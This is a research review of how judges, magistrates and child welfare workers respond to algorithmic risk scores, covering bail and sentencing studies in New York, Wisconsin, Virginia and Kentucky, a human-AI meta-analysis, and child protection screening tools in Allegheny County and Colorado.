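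Released defendants can be an unreliable guide to how detained defendants with the same age and record would have behaved, because judges may have detained people for reasons the record leaves out. Suppose two defendants look identical on paper, and the judge jails the one who talked in court about leaving the state. The other defendant's perfect attendance is weak evidence of what the jailed one would have done. Assuming they would have behaved alike would make the jailed defendant look safer than he was and the judge look needlessly harsh.

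Judges also have aims besides prediction, which creates what researchers call the omitted payoff problem. A sentencing judge normally considers punishment and deterrence. A bail judge might release a single parent at high risk of missing court, because jail would leave the children without a caregiver. A study that measures only missed hearings would count this as a bad prediction, even if the judge had estimated the risk perfectly.

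A randomised trial avoids much of the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that it can measure how advice changes the number of needless restrictions, even though nobody can count those restrictions directly. For example, a judge might see AI advice for only one of two randomly formed groups of 1,000 defendants. Apart from chance, both groups contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. If the judge releases 500 of these people without bail in the group without advice and 530 in the group with it, the advice must have prevented 30 needless restrictions. The effect is the same whether the number of needless restrictions fell from 200 to 170 or from 100 to 70.

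This reasoning works only if the advice affects defendants through the judge's decision and in no other way. It would fail, for example, if the judge read out the score and frightened a defendant into behaving. The method also can't give an exact result for an AI that decides alone, because nobody sees what would have happened if the AI had released people whom the judge restricted. Instead, it gives a range, which narrows the more often the judge and the AI agree.

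Benefits agencies have an easier task in principle. They can reopen a random sample of claims, including those where the official accepted the AI's recommendation, and check them against payslips and other evidence. That would give them estimates of *a*, *r* and *q* without a trial, as long as the people rechecking the claims didn't know what the AI had recommended.

### New York judges against an algorithm

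*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York City judges with a machine-learning algorithm, using records of about 758,000 bail decisions that followed arrests between 2008 and 2013 rather than a randomised trial. The researchers chose bail partly to reduce the omitted payoff problem. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, the law limited these judges to considering the risk that defendants posed if released, so punishment wasn't supposed to matter. Kleinberg and colleagues also tested whether their results would hold if judges cared about a defendant's job or marriage.

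To deal with selective labels, the researchers relied on New York courts assigning cases to judges roughly at random, and on some judges being much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a stricter judge releases 80 out of 100 similar ones. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 releases are all known, so the researchers can use the algorithm to pick the ten riskiest, treat them as jailed, and count the missed hearings among the other 80. They can then compare that count with the missed hearings among the 80 people the stricter judge released. Both groups have the same release rate, so the comparison doesn't penalise a judge for being lenient. Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, whose outcomes if released are unknown, so the researchers tested a range of assumptions about them.

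In these simulations, the algorithm could cut crime (here, mostly missed hearings) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could do this while reducing racial disparities.

The study also suggests where the judges went wrong. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the riskiest defendants. Judges also seemed to pay too much attention to the current charge. They often released high-risk people who faced a minor charge and treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it learned their usual habits without the day-to-day inconsistency in their decisions.

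These gains are for an algorithm that replaces the judge. Kleinberg and colleagues did not test how judges would use its predictions as advice, and judges who overrode many of them could have lost some or all of the gains.

### Which judges make mistakes, and about whom

Kleinberg and colleagues drew their conclusions from the pooled decisions of many judges. According to *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022), those conclusions hold only if all the judges had the same preferences, those preferences didn't depend on the type of defendant, and the judges all had equally good private information. Rambachan reanalysed the New York data one judge at a time without these strong assumptions. He asked whether any set of preferences and any extra information from the courtroom could justify a judge's decisions.

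The test checks whether a judge seems to have ranked defendants in the wrong order of risk. Suppose a judge releases one group of defendants, and 40% of them miss court. The same judge jails another group of the same race and age, of whom at most 25% would have missed court. This upper limit comes from the decisions of more lenient judges, who released many similar people. A consistent judge could accept a 40% risk or refuse a 25% risk, depending on how they weigh jailing people against missed hearings, but would not do both. Information from the courtroom can't explain the pattern either, because the percentages describe what the groups did or could have done, whatever the judge knew.

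*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, about 243,000 in total. Between 20% and 32% of the judges failed, depending on which characteristics the researchers assumed the judges could care about. These figures are a lower limit, and they are adjusted for the few failures expected by chance when many judges are tested. The judges who failed reacted too little to differences in risk. Their largest mistakes all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk, and every judge passed when the researchers tested only decisions about the defendants in between.

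Passing the test means only that some set of preferences and information could explain the judge's decisions, not that the judge predicted well. Failing isn't conclusive proof of a mistake either. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which the court data don't record. If judges want to keep people with certain family ties out of jail, and those people are also more likely to miss court, a deliberate choice could look like a bad prediction. New York has changed its bail law since then, so its judges may now make fewer or different mistakes.

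The reanalysis weakens the case for replacing judges. Rambachan scored decisions by a weighted average of missed hearings and detentions, and made the least favourable assumption about detained defendants that the data allowed. Among the judges who failed the test, using an algorithm only for the highest- and lowest-risk defendants never worsened this score and improved it by up to 20%. Using the algorithm for every defendant could make the score up to 25% worse, depending on the weight given to needless detentions. One possible reason is that judges have useful information about medium-risk defendants that the algorithm lacks. Kleinberg and colleagues' results suggested that an algorithm could outperform judges in general, but Rambachan's support only the narrower claim that it could outperform some judges on the cases that ought to be easiest.

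### Judges as short decision trees

A comparison with "the unaided judge" also depends on judges being similar enough for an average to be meaningful. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, using 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In each case, the magistrate either granted a personal bond, which requires no cash payment, or set a cash amount the defendant had to pay to go free.

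The researchers tried to imitate each magistrate with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age, earlier warrants and pending cases. Many trees can match the same magistrate about equally well, so they collected all the good ones instead of using only the best. Between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's decisions didn't fit any good tree. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of these decisions and found a reason for every mismatch. Some had data errors, some involved charges outside the county, and in others the magistrate had mentioned a detail that wasn't in the database.

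With those cases set aside, trees with no more than five questions in a row matched between 75% and 100% of each magistrate's decisions, and at least 85% for 17 of the 21 magistrates. These results are less impressive than they sound because the researchers had already removed the cases that the trees got wrong. Magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would have done well too.

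The differences between magistrates are more important for judging human review. When the researchers matched similar cases, a magistrate made the same decision 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. An AI tool could therefore make better decisions than one magistrate and worse decisions than another, and an average across magistrates would not show either result.

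The decisions that no decision tree could explain are also the ones in which a magistrate was most likely to know something that a tool didn't, so human review has the best chance of correcting an AI recommendation in those cases. But Manchanda and colleagues studied only what the magistrates decided and had no data on how defendants behaved afterwards, so their study can't show whether the extra details led to better decisions.

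### What happens when people and AI work together

There is much more evidence about combining people with AI outside the courts. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Researchers usually consider a *g* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

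| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| – in tasks that involve choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| – in tasks that involve creating something, such as text | +0.19 |
| – when the person alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| – when the AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 |

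People usually did better with AI help, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain on creative tasks was small enough to be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and choices was too large to be due to chance. Bail and benefits decisions are mostly choices between set options, so the negative result for choices is more relevant to them.

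The largest difference depended on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. In terms of the formula, a skilled person's overrides would correct more of the AI's errors and reverse fewer of its right answers. If so, a human reviewer adds the least accuracy where the AI is furthest ahead, which is also where an agency will be most tempted to rely on the AI.

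Which figure matters depends on what the law allows. If a judge must make the decision, the AI can't decide alone, so +0.64 is the relevant figure. If an agency could lawfully automate some routine approvals, −0.23 is relevant because the agency would need to know whether its reviewers were making those decisions worse. Either average may be a poor forecast for a particular tool, because results varied enormously between experiments. The experiments also took place before the current generation of language models, and they measured outcomes such as accuracy and quality on tasks that researchers chose.

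People and AI can also do better together than this average suggests. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of realistic written cases. Groups that combined doctors' and AI models' diagnoses were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes that tended to cancel out. This differs from the usual arrangement in government, where one official sees one recommendation and may already have anchored on it.

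The design of the experiments may also have held people back. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and found that most of the studies gave participants little opportunity to learn when the AI was reliable. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told people whether their answers had been right, but this evidence is tentative. Vaccaro and colleagues had found that explanations from the AI made no significant difference on average. In the reanalysis, explanations were associated with better results than the human or the AI could achieve alone when people also got feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. The studies differed in other ways too, so experiments that deliberately vary the feedback would provide stronger evidence.

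Even if feedback works, bail judges could get it only for the defendants they release.

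## What judges do with risk scores in bail and sentencing

Some American courts have used risk scores for more than twenty years, so researchers can study how judges respond to them in real cases. Most of the evidence comes from court records, where it is hard to separate a tool's effect from other changes that happened at the same time. The main exception is a randomised trial in Wisconsin, in which the last digit of the case number determined whether the judge saw a score.

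### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, which includes the city of Madison, officials called commissioners hold the first hearing after an arrest. A commissioner can release the defendant on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or set cash bail, which the defendant must pay to go free. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated PSA scores for all eligible defendants. The commissioner and the lawyers got a printout with the scores, the criminal history behind them and the recommendation from the county's grid only if the case number was even. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they came in. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers because only the clerk knew which were coming up.

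Imai and colleagues analysed the first year of cases, with a year of follow-up. They counted only each person's first arrest, which left 1,891 cases. Their counts give these rates:

| | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail, smaller amounts | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Cash bail, more than $1,000 | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed a hearing | 29.3% | 29.7% |
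| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New arrest for violence | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The two columns are nearly the same, but the printout could still have made the commissioner stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore checked how often the commissioner's decision differed from the tool's recommendation. It differed in slightly more than 30% of cases without a printout and in about a quarter with one, a fall of 5.6 percentage points.

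The commissioner's decisions matched the recommendation in three out of four hearings with a printout, and in about 70% of hearings where the commissioner hadn't seen the recommendation. If the county had looked only at the hearings with a printout, it could have mistaken most of this agreement for deference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges followed recommendations they had seen, but that figure is closer to the rate for hearings without a printout.

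In about two-thirds of the disagreements, the commissioner was more lenient than the tool, giving a signature bond when the tool would have recommended cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that these cases made up 20.7% of all hearings without a printout.

The printout made no significant difference to the commissioner's overall error rate, to needless cash bail or to releases that ended in a new arrest. Following the tool in every case would have led to more needless cash bail than his own decisions did, without clearly preventing more arrests, so his frequent disagreement with it doesn't look like algorithm aversion. He wasn't especially good at spotting the tool's mistakes either. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the tool recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond, and found no clear sign in either group that the printout helped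 him choose which recommendations to override.

They also looked for the cases where a printout would be most useful. The best rule they found was to provide one only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present, which would have cut the error rate by only about one percentage point. Llama 3, an open language model much weaker than today's, did no better than the PSA when given the same facts, and was also harsher than the commissioner.

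The first-year data suggest that the printout may have affected decisions about men and women differently. The share of women who got a signature bond was 79% without a printout and 84% with one, while the share of men was 74% without and 72% with. Imai and colleagues describe this as suggestive, since only 400 of the cases involved women. Women seemed to get more lenient treatment whether or not they were high-risk, so the printout may have widened an existing gap between the sexes without helping the commissioner distinguish high-risk women from low-risk women.

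### One commissioner

The trial covered thousands of cases but very few decision-makers. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that a single commissioner, Jason Hanson, held the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings. The large number of cases makes the estimates of his behaviour fairly precise, but they provide almost no evidence of how another commissioner would have responded. Two commissioners could easily differ, as magistrates in Harris County often did.

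Hanson told the researchers that when he read the printout, he looked first at the score for failure to appear and at any hearings the defendant had missed in the past two years. Then he checked for a pending case, which the prosecutor did not always know about, and looked at the arrest score. He paid little attention to the violence flag. He also paid less attention to the grid's recommendation than to the scores, because he doubted that the recommendation was based on evidence. So Ben-Michael and colleagues measured how often he followed a part of the printout that he didn't much trust. He may have used the rest mainly as a reliable summary of the defendant's record, which is valuable in a hearing that lasts three to seven minutes.

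He also said he got better at guessing the scores in cases without a printout. If his guesses were good, the tool affected his decisions in both groups, and the trial underestimates its influence.

Wisconsin law also makes the results harder to interpret. Commissioners may set cash bail only at the amount needed to make the defendant return to court, so Hanson focused on the risk of a missed hearing, while Ben-Michael and colleagues' main results are about new arrests. If a defendant was likely to attend court but also likely to be arrested again, a signature bond could be correct under the statute but an error in their analysis. Imai and colleagues did look at missed hearings and found little overall effect there either.

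Hanson called the tool "the best tool I have". When one of the researchers asked what he would say if it turned out to have no effect on missed hearings, new crimes or time in jail, he said he would be "astonished".

### Changed decisions, same outcomes

The final results were close to what Hanson would have found astonishing. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, had the cases from the whole trial and two years of follow-up. They found that the printout did change decisions, modestly, in the direction of the recommendations. The clearest example they give is defendants with an arrest score of 5, the second highest:

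| Arrest score of 5 | No printout | Printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% |

But new arrests, missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness stayed about the same. Over the whole trial, 28% of cases with a printout led to a new arrest, compared with 27% of those without.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The first is that the PSA didn't predict well in Dane County, where people with high scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. The second is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that it would change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants, who would misbehave after a signature bond but not after cash bail. Imai and colleagues' estimates for missed hearings are broadly similar.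 About 67% of defendants would attend court and 20% would miss a hearing whatever the commissioner decided, while the decision would matter for the remaining 13%.

The second explanation would limit any tool, however accurate. Of every 1,000 defendants with an arrest score of 5, the printout moved about 130 from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5% of those 130 respond to bail, the printout changed the behaviour of six or seven people, too few for the trial to detect. The lack of change in arrests is therefore poor evidence that Hanson ignored the scores. He seems to have followed them often enough to make many more people pay for their release, without any measurable gain in public safety.

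According to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Dane County staff began printing the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020. The final summary of the results came out four years later. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing in the county before another official, Asmus. The defendant had three pending cases, one of them over a fight with his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash. Asmus called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant a signature bond. Using the score to settle close calls like this could change a fair number of decisions, even if officials never appear to follow it blindly.

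### Partial compliance in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003. It identifies people with a low risk of reoffending and recommends an alternative to prison or jail, such as probation. The judge can decline the recommendation. A section of the Code of Virginia, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool*, now requires the judge to make the decision, regardless of what a tool recommends.

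Judges had explicit instructions that a risk assessment tool should reduce the prison population, according to Megan Stevenson's abstract for Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021). *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the scores, but that the tool led to no detectable fall in incarceration or gain in public safety. The 2019 version of the paper reported that people with low scores got shorter sentences and people with high scores got longer ones, even though the tool was meant to identify people who didn't need prison.

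The scores' influence also seemed to decline over time, the opposite of what we would expect from automation bias if judges grew complacent as they got used to the tool. The judges might have lost confidence in the scores, or they might have learned what produces a high score and stopped needing to look, as Hanson did to some extent in Wisconsin.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the study, age, employment, marital status and race all helped to predict when a judge would depart from the tool's advice. A departure based on age need not be a mistake. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so risk tools usually give them higher risk scores, but a judge may think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. Stevenson and Doleac think the pattern of departures suggests that judges had aims other than preventing crime, in which case a better prediction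 would not have changed their minds.

The departures were also associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against another racial group may be the reason, but unrecorded differences between the cases could also explain the pattern.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. Because of the selective labels problem, the simulation has to assume that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges were imprisoning people who were more likely to reoffend than their scores indicated, full compliance would have increased reoffending by more than the simulation estimates.

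The results of a second Virginia study are more favourable to the tool. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research by Yi-Jen Ho on more than 50,000 convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny. A recommendation for an alternative punishment made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% more likely for fraud and 6% more likely for larceny. Jail terms for people with such a recommendation were nearly a month shorter on average.

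Ho's figures don't necessarily contradict Stevenson and Doleac's. Ho's cover low-risk people, while theirs also include people with high scores, whose longer sentences could offset the reductions for low-risk people.

Ho also found that when the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration, 14% of offenders reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with nearly 26% if the judge chose incarceration instead. Ho concludes that following the tool reduces both incarceration and reoffending. The two percentages alone can't establish that. Jail may have made people more likely to reoffend, in which case the overrides did harm. But the judges may also have noticed warning signs that the tool missed and used good judgment in jailing people who were already more dangerous.

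More troublingly, Ho found that judges treated Black and white defendants about equally based on the scores alone, but were more likely to reject the tool's recommendation of an alternative to jail if the defendant was Black. Black offenders were 6% less likely to get an alternative than similar white offenders, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. This looks like selective adherence, which a county would miss if it checked only the tool for bias, because the difference arises when judges decide which recommendations to accept. The tool did reduce the sentencing gap between men and women.

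### Kentucky and protection from blame

Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases there and found that the law changed the kind of bail judges set but increased releases only slightly. Missed hearings and crime before trial also increased. The changes in bail and releases faded as judges returned to their old habits. In a summary of the Kentucky and Virginia reforms, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) say the effects of risk assessment tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

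The Kentucky law made release without cash bail the default for people with low or moderate scores, and judges had to give a reason to depart from it. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to depart from the default when a moderate-risk defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white. As in Virginia, judges seem to have been less willing to accept lenient advice about Black defendants.

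In a later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Albright used the fact that Kentucky judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made a lenient decision more likely in borderline cases, beyond anything the judge learned from the risk prediction itself. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects the judge's reputation. A judge who releases someone without cash bail may end up in the newspaper if that person commits a violent crime. If the official recommendation was to release them, the judge can cite it to defend the decision.

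The results fit this explanation, but they don't show what the judges were thinking. Judges may also accept a default to save effort, or because they take the recommendation as a sign of what colleagues and lawmakers consider normal. If protection from blame is the reason, the wording of the local grid could have a large effect even when the scores are useless. The effect would probably be largest when the grid recommends release, because judges rarely get blamed for a needless detention.

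Studies that compare a court before and after it adopts a tool are easy to misread, because courts usually change several things at once. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after adopting the PSA and related policies, with no increase in missed hearings or new charges. That is a good result for the reforms as a whole, but the county already used a different risk tool, and the new policies may have mattered more than the new scores. Greiner and colleagues report that Dane County also shortened the wait for a first hearing, cut back on drug testing and began sending text-message reminders. In a comparison of the years before and after 2017, the effects of the text messages might have looked like effects of the PSA. The randomised trial avoided this problem because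 the other reforms affected both groups.

### The judges whose overrides helped

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether each judge's overrides improved on the algorithm. Like the New York studies, theirs dealt with missing outcomes by using the near-random assignment of bail cases to judges. In their 2023 working paper, they report that about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Most of the judges who did worse made overrides that were no better than random.

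To find out what the successful judges were doing, the researchers collected details from case files that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers then trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, with and without these details. The details improved the model's predictions of the successful judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the other judges' decisions. This suggests that the successful judges used the additional information consistently.

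The two groups also reacted to different facts. The successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced a charge of violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which may feel like an obvious warning sign but did little to predict whether someone would miss court or commit a crime.

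The study covered only 62 judges, so the successful group may have contained about six people, and the explanation for their success is tentative. But the study casts doubt on the common argument that judges should stay in charge because they know things the algorithm doesn't. Nearly all judges know such things, and most of those in this study didn't use them well. The study also makes the Dane County result harder to generalise, because a trial with one commissioner can't show whether he belonged to the successful tenth.

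### Do judges rely on scores too much?

The largest pooled analysis of these tools is a 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues, which combined 22 observational studies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report its main results as odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending, meaning that the odds with a tool were 63% and 85% of the odds without one. If a court would otherwise lock up 50 of 100 people, it would lock up about 39 with the tool. If 28 of 100 people would otherwise reoffend, about 25 would reoffend with the tool.

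Locking up 11 fewer people out of every 100 would be a big change for most courts, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small. But Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low, and more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The better-designed studies of Dane County and Virginia did not find a fall close to 11 points. In a 2024 review of 21 articles on race and ethnicity, Lawson and colleagues found little evidence that the tools had unequal effects, but they also reported a shortage of good studies.

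Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from this research that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. That seems right for average outcomes. They also argue that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely too much on the tools, which should calm fears about automation bias. They base this on the frequent overrides in several studies, the lack of any effect on errors in Dane County, and the declining influence of the scores in Virginia.

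These findings show that judges don't simply approve whatever a computer recommends. Other people in the justice system can be even more resistant. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicted sentences. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, but they used it so little that the researchers couldn't measure its effect on sentences. Some distrusted it because it lacked information they had, even though its predictions were more accurate than their intuition.

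Frequent overrides are weak evidence against automation bias. A judge who overrides 30% of recommendations at random still follows 70% of the wrong ones, and also rejects 30% of the right ones. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's findings suggest that this is realistic, since most of the judges they studied overrode the algorithm about as accurately as they would have at random.

The Dane County trial can't settle the question either. A conclusion about judges in general needs a large number of judges, even though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the trial as reasonably powered because its first-year analysis covered 1,891 cases. The average effect on errors could also be close to zero if the printout improved some decisions and made others worse. Harm could have occurred, for example, in the stricter decisions for people with an arrest score of 5, where the commissioner moved towards a tool whose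 recommendations were harsher than his own decisions and which didn't predict very well.

Nearly all of the good studies come from the United States and cover only a few tools, so officials elsewhere may behave differently. Prison officials in Catalonia, though not judges, disagreed with their system far less often than commissioners in Dane County did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that the review was not a systematic search, and they call for more research on how overrides change over time.

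Applying the conclusion to newer tools would be even riskier. Hanson could disagree with the PSA because he also had a police affidavit and arguments from two lawyers. A judge who reads a language model's summary instead of the file may have little to check the summary against. The review excluded tools that generate legal documents, so it has no findings about them.

A defendant also can't learn from an average whether the judge relied too much on a score in their own case. In Dane County, about 13 out of every 100 people with an arrest score of 5 had to post cash bail because of the printout, but no one can tell from the data which 13 they were.

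## What caseworkers, police and immigration officials do with AI scores

Caseworkers and police officers should be more likely than judges to accept AI advice, because they often have a supervisor and a queue of waiting cases, and in some systems they must justify in writing any departure from the software's output. A judge who disagrees with a risk score can make a different order and explain it in court. In Poland and Spain, officials reportedly accepted AI advice almost every time, but child protection workers in the United States did not, even where disagreeing required a supervisor's approval.

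### The screening score in Allegheny County

Child protection agencies in the United States get about four million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, and they can't visit every family. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey, which found that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare. Researchers have closely studied one such tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016.

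A call worker hears the report, looks up the family in the county's records and decides whether to send an investigator, which the agency calls screening in. The records can include hundreds of items per family. The tool described in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) condenses them into a single score. For each child, one model estimates the chance that the county will later remove the child from home, and another estimates the chance of a further report. The software converts both estimates to a scale from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest number for any child in the family.

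If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in". Despite the label, the worker can still close the call without an investigation if a supervisor approves. Investigating a family with a low score needs no such approval, so disagreeing with the tool takes extra work only when the score is high.

The county investigated about 45% of the calls in the study both before and after the tool arrived, but workers chose different calls and were clearly taking the tool into account. Among calls that scored high enough for the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. (The researchers calculated scores retroactively for calls from before August 2016.)

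### Wrong scores on the screen

After the launch, a software fault made some database searches wrongly return zero, for example when a family had earlier contact with the agency. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. The comparison is unusually good evidence about automation bias because the calls were real, and an experiment that showed false scores to child protection workers would be unethical.

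Workers coped well with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The workers seem to have been right, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

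The results for scores that were too high are less reassuring. Workers investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. Before the tool existed, they had investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the label, about the same rate as for the mistaken labels. Many of the mislabeled families probably had correct scores just below 18, so investigating them may have been sensible anyway. Measuring automation bias here would require knowing how often workers would have investigated the same calls without the label.

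The workers also didn't need to notice that a score was wrong. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which didn't have the fault, and what they found may have worried them regardless of the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was important. They also point out that the workers had learned the job before the tool arrived, and that the tool gave no reasons for its scores. A list of reasons might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have persuaded workers not to check the records themselves. The study couldn't test any of these explanations. If the workers did well because they had learned the job without the tool, their replacements may do worse.

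### Black and white families

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues asked whether Allegheny's workers made the tool's racial disparities better or worse. After they published, the county sent them a corrected dataset, and they repeated the work in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The corrected rates of investigation, for calls where workers had a choice, are:

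| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that the workers reduced the tool's disparity by 10.8 points, which is true compared with a hypothetical county that investigated every family the tool rated as high risk. No county did this, and it would have meant investigating 58% of all the children, many more than the workers did. The gap was barely different from the one in the workers' own earlier decisions, so the tool did little or nothing to reduce the disparity they already had.

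The original paper also found that the tool alone would have been more accurate than workers using it, at 51.0% against 46.5%. With the corrected data, the workers were more accurate, at 50.4% against 48.4% for the tool alone. Stapleton and colleagues now think it's impossible to tell from the data which is more accurate. One reason is that the tool predicts events such as removal from home, which the county can bring about by deciding to investigate. The omitted payoff problem also applies, because workers were trying to judge other things besides the events the tool predicts.

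### A randomised trial in Colorado

Neither Allegheny study could show whether the tool made children safer. To test this with a similar tool, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county that enrolled 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to go through new reports. After the team heard a report read out, someone, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. It showed a score from 1 to 20 for families in one randomly chosen group and no score for the others. The team then had to decide unanimously.

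The score estimated the chance that the county would remove the child from home within two years. That chance was under 0.5% for a score of 1 and 48% for a score of 20. Most of the tool's predictive power came from the household's past contact with the agency, and it did not use the new allegation. Managers encouraged teams to look at the score but did not require them to. Teams recorded the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

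Grimon and Mills then counted hospital visits of kinds that researchers associate with abuse or neglect, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect:

| Per 100 children | No score | Score available | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency and other high-priority visits | 54.3 | 47.4 | 0.112 |
| Injury admissions | 16.6 | 13.2 | 0.068 |
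| Avoidable emergency room visits | 13.7 | 12.1 | 0.335 |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | 4.5 | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.585 |

None of these differences, including the 21% fall in injury admissions, is significant at the 5% level. Combined into one index, they show a fall in harm of 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance, but not their method of combining them. The estimates all point in the same direction, although one hospital visit can count towards several measures. The study found no detectable change in new reports or in removals from home. This is encouraging evidence that the tool protected children, and the same result in a second county would make it more convincing.

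Seeing the scores did not make the teams more likely to investigate children with high scores, and they investigated about 30% of families with or without the tool. With the tool, they seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above average with it.

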